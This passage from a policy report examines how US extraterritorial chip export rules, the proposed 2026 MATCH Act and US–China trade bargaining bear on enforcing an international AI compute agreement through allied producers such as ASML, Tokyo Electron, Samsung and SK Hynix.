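These differences left Dutch and Japanese companies with more freedom than their American competitors. In 2023 Senate testimony quoted by CSIS, former Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf listed three gaps in the January deal: it did not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese plants, did not restrict named companies, and had no specific controls on supplies for China's own toolmakers. The allies could also be more generous with licences. BIS generally presumes it should refuse licences for AI chips going to China, but Japan reportedly did not plan to apply such a presumption to its tools.

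Without an FDPR, a country's companies can sometimes avoid its export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for several chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rules did not apply. The move was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the controls. A toolmaker could try the same with a factory in Malaysia or Singapore, although it is much harder to move production of a lithography machine than of a chemical.

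Some allies have other laws that partly fill these gaps. South Korea has often used a law against leaks of industrial technology to stop companies from taking know-how to China, and Taiwan restricts what its citizens and companies can do for the Chinese chip industry. The Korean law is meant to protect the country's competitive position, so it may not help with an AI agreement. A Korean ministry might well block the transfer of a memory design to China but allow the sale of finished memory.

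CSIS concludes that missing powers explain only part of the difference between the United States and its allies, since the Netherlands and Japan could have listed the tools earlier had they wanted to. This is mostly encouraging for an AI agreement, because a producer state that wants to follow the agreement's export rules can probably do so by ministerial order, without ratifying anything or passing a new law. But a state cannot easily use a list to control an item after it is sold, or to stop a company from supplying it through a factory in another country.

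### Zero thresholds, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, BIS began to close the gap in its controls on foreign-made tools. It added more tools to its control list and set the de minimis threshold at zero for one class of lithography machine going to advanced Chinese logic chip plants. The class covered ASML's 1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch regulation had left out because they were slightly less precise. Machines were exempt only if they came from a country that had put them on its own control list.

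In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its export control list, and ASML then applied for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The government cited its own security interests, which were probably part of the reason, but the American rule gave it another. A Dutch company had been asking a foreign government for permission to export Dutch machines, and the Netherlands could end this by adopting the control itself.

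American officials wanted controls on more than two models of chipmaking tool. During 2024 they told the Dutch and Japanese governments that they were considering an FDPR for chipmaking tools in general. BIS issued one on 2 December, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and gave companies until 31 December to comply with most of it.

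The rule added two versions of the FDPR. One covers the most advanced tools if the seller knows they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of tools if they are going to companies that BIS marked on the Entity List for their role in advanced chip production.

The Huawei rule depends on how a company made the product. Both versions of the 2024 rule also reach products that merely contain something, such as a chip, from a plant with listed American-derived equipment. BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero for tools containing an American chip.

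Suppose a Korean company wants to sell an advanced etching machine to a Chinese chip plant. It built the machine without American technology, and the only American part is a $10 chip on a control board. With a zero threshold, that chip brings the machine under the EAR. The company could replace it with a chip from a Taiwanese plant, but if that plant uses a qualifying American tool, the machine falls under the FDPR. The company would therefore need a chip made, tested and packaged without any such tool.

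Hardly any such chips exist. BIS therefore told exporters to treat even one chip in a tool as a warning sign that the rule applies, and to resolve that warning sign before shipping. CSIS says the rule in effect treats practically every chip in the world as American. Toolmakers could avoid the older rules by designing out American parts, but they cannot build a modern machine without chips.

### Which countries were exempt

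For advanced tools going to China, the rule exempts exporters in two situations.

1. The exporter is located in one of 33 countries that BIS names in an annex. Japan and the Netherlands are on it, along with most of the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia. South Korea and Taiwan are not.

2. The exporter is located in a country with equivalent controls. BIS defines this to mean that the country has the item on its own control list and applies the same policy as the United States when it reviews licence applications.

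Neither exemption is open to a company with its headquarters in China.

A country on the annex does not have to match US controls to be exempt, although many accounts treat these exemptions as a single one for allies with matching rules. BIS justified the annex by saying that its members belong to multilateral export control groups and "have the authority to control" the most important tools, but it did not require them to use that authority. Iceland and Latvia are on the annex. If the Netherlands repealed its 2023 regulation, Dutch companies would remain exempt until BIS changed the list.

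South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and CSIS counts it among the countries that can add chipmaking tools to their control lists. BIS's stated reason for exempting the 33 countries would therefore apply to South Korea too, so its exclusion looks like a policy choice. South Korea and Taiwan could still qualify by adopting equivalent controls, but they would have to meet a stricter test than the Netherlands and Japan did.

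The exemption is incomplete even for the 33. A Dutch company may need an American licence to ship an older immersion machine from a warehouse in Singapore to one of the marked Chinese companies, or to transfer such a machine to one of them within China. The exemption for advanced tools depends on where the exporter is located, so a company can lose it by shipping from somewhere else. That at least makes it harder to escape the controls by moving production abroad, as the Japanese chemical companies did.

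### South Korea's memory chips

The December 2024 rule also added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which comes from South Korean companies, to the control list. BIS wanted to slow China's production of AI chips, which depended on imported HBM.

BIS controlled memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of area. For a stack of 100 square millimetres, the limit is 200 gigabytes per second. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

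Samsung and SK Hynix now needed a licence to send HBM from South Korea to China, and BIS would presume denial if the buyer was a Chinese company. CSIS mentions a possible future exemption for South Korea if it adopts equivalent controls, but under the rule, countries can earn that exemption only for chipmaking tools, not for HBM. Samsung probably lost more business than SK Hynix, which was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia.

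An exception covers less powerful HBM that companies ship to China only for packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. The seller must be from the United States or a close ally, such as South Korea, and must send the memory straight to the packaging site. Unless an American or allied company runs that site, the finished chips must go back to the seller, who must count the memory stacks inside them. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must find out why or report it to BIS within 60 days.

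This is a small version of the third task in an AI agreement, reporting and counting chips. It shows that the United States can make Korean companies keep such records without Korean legislation, by making the records a condition of a sale. But a company that sells its memory in Korea or to another ally does not need the exception, so BIS has no comparable count of the stacks that never go to China.

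### Samsung and SK Hynix's plants in China

The United States also has leverage over the Korean companies because both have large memory plants in China that depend on American tools. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel for $9 billion in 2020 and took it over shortly before the October 2022 controls.

At first the United States gave both companies a one-year waiver. In 2023 it made them "validated end-users" for most American equipment, so their suppliers could ship it to these plants without a licence. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, describes the status as effectively indefinite, but it lasted about two years.

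On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and announced that it would end. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) noted that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege. BIS intended to grant the companies licences to keep their plants running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. According to *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), it expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. BIS made the change without asking for public comment.

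The authorisations ended on 31 December 2025. One day earlier, Business Recorder (2025) reported that the US government had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, which cover certain equipment up to set quantities. This was the third set of American terms for the Korean companies' plants in just over three years. In November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027.

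The strict new terms soon held up SK Hynix's plan to install American tools in an empty cleanroom at Dalian. The company argued that this was not an expansion because the building already existed. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to use revenue from Dalian to help pay for two NAND plants in New York State, at a cost of about $45 billion. Solidigm's managers met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department neither approved nor formally refused the licence.

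The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that Solidigm had dropped its New York plan. A weaker NAND market was also a factor. The US government had kept its policy even though doing so put a very large investment in the United States at risk, which suggests that the limits on the Korean plants are more than a bargaining position.

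The limits may be looser for equipment that replaces what a plant already has. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies were spending more to upgrade their existing NAND lines in China, with work due to continue through 2027. It is unclear how much of this work needs American tools. The companies may also be buying what they can before the terms change again.

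Under an AI agreement, annual licences would give the United States strong control over a company. If Samsung broke the agreement's export rules, the United States could refuse its next licence, and the plant at Xi'an would gradually fall behind and then run short of parts. But Samsung would be punished for decisions that the Korean government might have made. The control also exists only because these companies built plants in China, since the United States requires no such licence for their plants in South Korea.

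### Whether the threat replaced allied action or produced it

The American threat mostly produced allied action in the Netherlands and Japan, and replaced it in South Korea.

The evidence that US extraterritorial rules influenced allied governments is weaker for 2023 than for 2024. When the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to act in January 2023, BIS had no foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking tools and no zero de minimis threshold. They may have feared that BIS would introduce them, but they also shared some of the American concern about China, and a close ally was asking for help. China opposed the controls, and its ambassador in The Hague publicly warned of consequences. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered. The Dutch decision of September 2024 is clearer, because BIS had claimed jurisdiction over two specific machines and offered to give up that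 jurisdiction if the Netherlands controlled them, which it then did.

An allied government that legislates gains the power to decide on licences itself. The Netherlands can approve a sale that the United States would have refused. The United States also gains, because Dutch customs officers and prosecutors can enforce a Dutch rule in the Netherlands and BIS cannot. Both governments are probably better off than they would be with an American rule that the Dutch government resented. The drawbacks for the United States are that the allied rule may be weaker, as it was in 2023, and that American officials have to keep asking for updates.

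The United States wrote the rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, without offering South Korea this choice. Korean companies had to comply within a month, while the Japanese and Dutch measures took nine to eleven months. One reason may be that the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan more, since American plants also depend on tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron. South Korea's memory is just as important, but its makers had more to lose in China if Washington withdrew their authorisations.

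Both methods support the weak claim, that a producer state can stay outside an AI agreement while its exports follow the agreement's rules. The methods carry different risks. A Dutch minister can withdraw a regulation about as easily as a predecessor issued it, and an American official can change the terms for Korean companies at a few months' notice, for reasons unrelated to AI. Neither country has made the United States or China any promise enforceable under a treaty. In 2026 members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would more bluntly make allies choose between aligning their controls with the American ones and having their companies come under US rules.

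## The MATCH Act of 2026: align or come under US rules

In 2024 the Dutch government ended American licensing of two ASML machines by putting them on its own control list. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let allied governments avoid US licensing in the same way for almost all advanced chipmaking equipment. They would have some months to match American controls on sales to China. If a government did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to exports by that country's companies.

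The bill is the closest thing to a detailed plan for replacing an ally's consent. Allies would preferably align their export rules through their own law, and US jurisdiction would apply if they did not. Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December 2026.

### From enactment to expiry

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 and rewrote it later that month. The new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the following sequence.

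1. From the day of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments ask allied governments for two sets of controls. One covers sales of "key chokepoint" equipment to anywhere in China. The other covers sales of nearly any chipmaking item to China's advanced chip plants and its toolmakers, and the servicing of such items there.

2. Within 90 days, the departments identify the equipment and the plants. A tool or component qualifies if no adversary country makes a comparable one in high volume.

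3. Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the talks and on any further incentives that allies might need.

4. Within 240 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allied governments are taking concrete steps.

5. If they cannot certify, the Commerce Secretary must extend US controls to equipment exported from the countries they named.

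6. Once an ally complies, the departments may lift the US controls on its exports. If the ally later weakens its rules, for example by granting licences too freely, they must reimpose the US controls within 60 days.

7. The law expires five years after enactment.

The controls also apply to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt.

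Allies would have had less time under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) as introduced and its companion, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | House and Senate bills as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identify equipment and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
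| Report on diplomacy | 90 days | 120 days |
| Certify allied controls or extend US ones | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Final deadline with extension | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing of tools in listed Chinese plants | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |

Even 300 days is tight. The Japanese and Dutch measures of 2023 took about that long, and they only added tools to a list. To align with the MATCH Act, allies would also have to control servicing and sales to particular plants, and Dutch law gives the government few powers to do this. The Dutch government could partly meet this requirement by requiring licences for spare parts and software updates, as measures with "the same practical effect" count under the bill. It might need a new law for the rest, so the US rules could take effect against an ally that was trying to comply.

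A single country can also prevent certification. The bill counts any friendly country that makes key equipment or components as a supplier, which probably includes Germany and South Korea as well as the Netherlands and Japan. The extended export controls would apply only to countries that had not aligned, but the House text does not limit the servicing controls in this way. If Germany refused, Tokyo Electron might need an American licence to repair its machines in a listed Chinese plant even though Japan had complied, at least until the departments exempted Japan. The Senate bill avoids this by treating each country separately. Before extending US controls, officials would also have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy.

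An ally that aligns its rules has no guarantee that the US will lift its controls. The departments "may" lift them but "shall" reimpose them, and they alone decide whether the ally's rules are good enough. Under a treaty, the Netherlands could have a say in that decision.

### Progress through the defence bill

The sponsors want to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner offered a revised text for this purpose, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It kept the 240 days, told officials to consult allies when choosing the equipment, and let them send their certifications and reports to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality could help an ally tighten its controls without a public quarrel with Beijing, but in an AI agreement it would prevent the other parties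 from seeing whether that ally had complied.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article posted by Senator Banks's office, said the Senate's defence bill would include the act too. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the act and two related chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

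Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed. Faisal also reported that negotiators had agreed to give allies 150 days to align and to require a licence for servicing instead of banning it, which would combine the Senate's deadline with the House's rule on servicing. These terms are provisional, since Faisal was writing for a small technology site before the final defence package was released.

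IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might slip to 2027. If it did, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Gallego still expected enough support for restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

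Each delay gives Chinese buyers more time to stockpile. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the 150-day and 240-day deadlines would fall at the end of May and the end of August 2027. By then, buyers would have had fourteen to seventeen months' notice since the bill's introduction. The drafters knew of this risk and required officials who extend the deadline to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

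### What ASML and Tokyo Electron need from the United States

As written, the act would cover almost any modern chipmaking machine. It would do so on similar grounds to the 2024 rule, but without that rule's standing exemption for exporters in the Netherlands and Japan. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* points out that no earlier rule covered whole categories of equipment regardless of how advanced the buyer's chips were.

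A legal claim of this kind works only on companies that need something from the United States, and ASML relies heavily on the country for both supplies and sales. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources for its DUV and EUV machines in San Diego, and other American sites supply modules and software. Its customers include Intel and Micron, and TSMC and Samsung use its machines in their US plants.

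Tokyo Electron makes most of its products in Japan, but it has American staff and customers, and many of its etching and deposition tools need radio-frequency generators to create plasma. American firms such as Advanced Energy and MKS are among the leading suppliers of these generators. The House substitute lists the generators as possible chokepoints, along with DUV light sources, lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

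The United States would find it hard to use its heaviest penalty, a denial order, against ASML. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant all depend on ASML's machines and engineers, so the order would stop American chip production too. The act offers a narrower method, restricting what companies may do with essential American components. The Commerce Department could, for example, let Cymer ship light sources to the Netherlands on condition that none goes into a machine for a listed Chinese plant. ASML could still build machines for other customers.

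This threat is much more credible than a denial order because it costs American chipmakers little and the first company that has to obey makes the part in California, where US officials can act without Dutch help. Officials do have to track the part into a finished machine and then to a customer. That is manageable for lithography machines, which ASML sells in the hundreds each year, but harder for generators, which toolmakers buy in much larger numbers.

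### Designing out American parts

Toolmakers can hardly leave US jurisdiction altogether, since their machines need chips. But to weaken US pressure, they only need to replace the parts that the US could withhold. Some of these would take much longer to replace than others.

- DUV light sources have one serious alternative, from Gigaphoton of Japan. ASML could probably switch within a few years, since it would have to match the new source to its optics and customers would have to test the result. The Japanese government would then hold some of the leverage that Washington holds now.

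- EUV light sources have no alternative. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, in a deal worth about €2 billion, largely to speed up work on EUV, and chipmakers began mass production with the machines only around 2019. A new European team without Cymer's engineers and patents would probably need about a decade and several billion euros.

- Radio-frequency generators are easier to replace. Japanese and German companies make them, so Tokyo Electron could probably change suppliers in one to three years. Its customers would have to retune their production processes for each changed tool.

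- American engineers and customers are not parts. A company could move its staff at great expense, but it could not replace Intel or Micron.

These estimates are rough, and toolmakers have good reason to keep their own private. The estimates suggest that a five-year law would outlast Tokyo Electron's dependence on American generators but not ASML's dependence on Cymer for EUV, and that an AI agreement lasting decades would outlast both.

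Neither company has much reason to pay for this just to save its Chinese sales, because the Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict many of them and China is trying to replace foreign tools. A toolmaker would instead be paying for protection against future American demands, and that protection becomes more valuable as the demands broaden. An agreement that relied on American parts for enforcement would therefore work better if the threat were rarely used.

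### Machines already in China

Chinese plants already have many Dutch and Japanese machines, which new export controls don't affect. The House substitute targets these machines by restricting servicing, which it defines to include remote help, software updates, training and advice as well as repairs.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this the act's largest potential effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in chip plants to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think that without these staff, the machines in China's most advanced plants would all be unusable within a year.

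That estimate is probably too high. The Chinese memory maker YMTC kept producing after American toolmakers such as Lam Research and KLA withdrew their staff in October 2022, and it later released more advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help YMTC then, so a joint withdrawal would hurt more. But Chinese plants could hire engineers trained by the toolmakers and take parts from spare machines. Lower output and more defects seem more likely than a complete shutdown. Lithography would probably suffer most, because the chambers that produce the laser light wear out and must be replaced regularly.

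The legal basis is also weaker for servicing than for sales. Suppose a Dutch engineer fits a Dutch part to a machine that ASML lawfully sold to a Chinese plant five years ago. The US rule on US persons does not apply to him or her. The bill suggests "clarifying" another rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service an item under US jurisdiction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. That rule suits smuggled machines but is hard to apply to one that was lawfully sold. The United States has a stronger legal claim to control replacement parts from San Diego, because each one is a new export.

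Control over servicing could be very useful to an AI agreement. Export controls lose most of their effect once a machine has shipped, but a plant needs servicing for as long as it operates, and a government can pause a service licence and later restore it. Engineers on site also learn which machines are running and how hard. They are not inspectors, and their customers would object if they reported what they saw. But a ban on servicing would remove some of the few outsiders who regularly enter these plants, so licensing suits an agreement better.

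### Sponsors and opponents

The sponsors argue that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts called the current controls a patchwork that Beijing bypasses through front companies. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, likewise argued for replacing controls on named companies with controls on the whole country.

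The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, since American suppliers generally still face the strictest terms, as TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* confirms. Three of them, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Equal rules could reduce the business they lose to foreign competitors but would not bring back their Chinese customers.

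The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding Dutch export policy. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). Dutch ministers were already lobbying in Washington in June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma cut short a foreign visit to lobby in Washington, which The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called a last-minute effort.

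The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June, partly to avoid this conflict by showing Congress that it was a reliable partner. This did not remove the threat, because the bill exempts allies based only on their actual controls, not on political cooperation.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in the dispute, but it was relaying a report by *Politico*. Germany has its own commercial interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also denied that European controls were leaking and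 offered closer coordination with the United States.

Japan's government appears to have been much quieter in public, although Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could all lose sales. It may prefer to negotiate privately, as it did in 2023. Japan's toolmakers are also doing well elsewhere. TrendForce cites an industry forecast that sales of Japanese chipmaking equipment will rise 26% in fiscal 2026, to 6.55 trillion yen, mainly because of demand for AI chips and memory.

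Estimates of ASML's possible losses differ. By Manufacturing Dive's figures, China accounted for about 30% of ASML's €32.7 billion in 2025 sales, or nearly €10 billion, but IO+ puts the more recent share at about a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion is at risk, which would be most of what ASML sells there. JP Morgan expects less damage and cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML would keep some sales to the exempt foreign-owned plants in China, and chipmakers elsewhere might expand to meet demand that Chinese plants could not.

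The Dutch government responded to the narrow American threat of 2024 by controlling two machines itself, but eight months after the much broader threat of 2026, the main result was lobbying. That may change if Congress passes the act, since a government has little reason to give way while it can still defeat the bill. Sjoerdsma also spoke in November of good progress in talks with Washington. But allied governments seem more willing to adopt a limited control themselves than to accept a general rule that lets Washington judge their export policy.

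### Use in an agreement that includes China

If China joined an AI agreement, the United States would need a law aimed at non-parties and at parties that broke the rules. The MATCH Act instead names China in its text, and no official could take China off the list. The State Department could add only countries under a US arms embargo, so India or the United Arab Emirates could stay outside both the agreement and the act while building large data centres.

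The act conflicts with an agreement less than it first appears to. The MIRI draft requires the Executive Council's consensus even for sales of chipmaking equipment between parties, so China might accept continued limits on what its plants can buy. But China would presumably insist on the same limits for plants in the United States and Taiwan, which the act doesn't impose.

The act could also obstruct sales that the council approves. If the council let ASML sell machines to a monitored Chinese plant that makes chips for cars, the Dutch government might be "materially weakening" its controls under the act by granting the licences. The Commerce Department would then have to reimpose American controls. Officials could probably tolerate a few exceptions, because a presumption of denial is not an absolute ban, but Congress would have to amend the act to allow regular trade.

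The Act's procedure would be easier to reuse for an AI agreement than the law itself. Congress could replace the list of adversaries with any state that had not joined the agreement or that the agreement's governing body had found in breach. That body, instead of two American departments, could judge whether an ally's controls were good enough. Allies would still face a deadline, with US rules as the fallback, but they would be matching rules that China and the United States had also accepted. These rules would cover exports and some servicing, but not how countries use chips domestically.

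Congress might not agree to such a change, since the sponsors are promoting the act as a way to help the United States stay ahead of China. BIS could build a similar system through regulation, but Tom's Hardware notes that any administration can loosen such rules without asking Congress. A statute would give the other parties more assurance, but one modeled on the MATCH Act would need a new vote in Congress every five years, whereas the MIRI draft has unlimited duration.

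## US rules suspended or relaxed in bargaining, 2025–2026

Unlike the MATCH Act, most American chip controls are regulations, which BIS can rewrite at any time. If these controls are to replace a Dutch or Korean promise, the other parties need to know how long they will last. In 2025 and 2026 the US government suspended one important export rule and relaxed another while negotiating with China over trade.

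### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and buy through it. BIS kept listing such firms, but companies could set up more.

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule combined the stakes of listed companies and applied at each step down the ownership chain. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a distributor in Singapore, the rule covered the distributor because their combined stake was 55%. If the distributor owned half of a firm in Malaysia, the rule covered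 that firm too, even though the listed companies' indirect share was only 27.5%. Sellers had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them even for an honest mistake.

BIS said the standard that the Affiliates Rule replaced was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security", but restored it six weeks later as part of a trade deal. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from 10 November. China agreed, among other things, to suspend new controls on rare earths and to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025. The published terms did not address purchases through subsidiaries, the problem the rule was meant to solve.

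BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule with one notice and no public comment, releasing all the unlisted affiliates it covered. Taking a single company off the Entity List is harder, because a committee of several US departments must agree unanimously. Under the suspension notice (Federal Register, 2025), the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

In September 2026, as Xi Jinping arrived in Washington, the US government announced a two-month extension of the trade truce, according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). On 9 November, BIS published its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended its suspension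 of the rare earth controls the same day, also until 10 January.

By early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks and then suspended for more than a year. Its future probably depends on the trade talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami that month and that their earlier meetings had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. The same leaders would presumably negotiate any AI agreement while also bargaining over chip controls, soybeans and tariffs.

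### China's rare-earth rules

China had its own extraterritorial rules to bargain with. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use these metals in strong magnets for electric cars, missiles and the motors of chipmaking machines.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Chinese government announced controls that resembled the American ones. Like the de minimis rule, they covered some foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths, and like the FDPR, they covered some made with Chinese technology. Magnets and certain other products were covered if listed Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a $1,000 magnet assembly containing $1 of that material.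 China also adopted a 50% ownership test for the subsidiaries of companies on its own lists, and planned to review applications case by case if the material was for making advanced chips.

China suspended these rules before the parts on foreign-made goods took effect, so nobody knows how well it could have enforced them. Chinese officials would have had to trace tiny amounts of metal through foreign factories, which is harder than tracing a lithography machine. But announcing the rules helped get a US rule suspended within about a month.

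The White House was too optimistic in saying that the deal meant the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. Global Rift notes that exporters still need a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets. China has only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January 2027 (Wang 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*).

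China would still have its rare earths under an AI agreement, but if it had joined, it would have less reason to use them against export rules it had helped write. The risk of retaliation is greater if the United States acts alone, and US allies share that risk because China can retaliate against their companies too.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, for example, is a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted sales to Nexperia as well.

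On 30 September 2025, a day after that rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. An Amsterdam court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The minister said the executive was endangering Nexperia's European operations and denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that the executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government may well have acted for both reasons.

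China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. A car needs many of these chips, and manufacturers cannot quickly approve substitutes, even for chips that cost a few cents.

The United States and China settled part of the dispute in their trade deal, to which the Netherlands was not a party, although Nexperia is a Dutch company. China promised the United States that it would allow exports of Nexperia's chips again. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November 2025.

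Even so, Nexperia remained split. Its Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant, which contributed to Wingtech's loss of 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

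BIS could suspend its rule by issuing a short notice, but the Dutch company could not undo the damage as easily. An ally that expects Washington to change course has good reason to wait before taking a similar risk.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The rules on Nvidia's chips changed even more often. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker version of its Hopper chips, to stay just within the limits that BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. This stopped the sales, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

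Trump made a much larger concession in December 2025, after the trade deal with Xi, when he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the rated computing power of the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the chips pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff before they go on to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

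This time most of the delay came from China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

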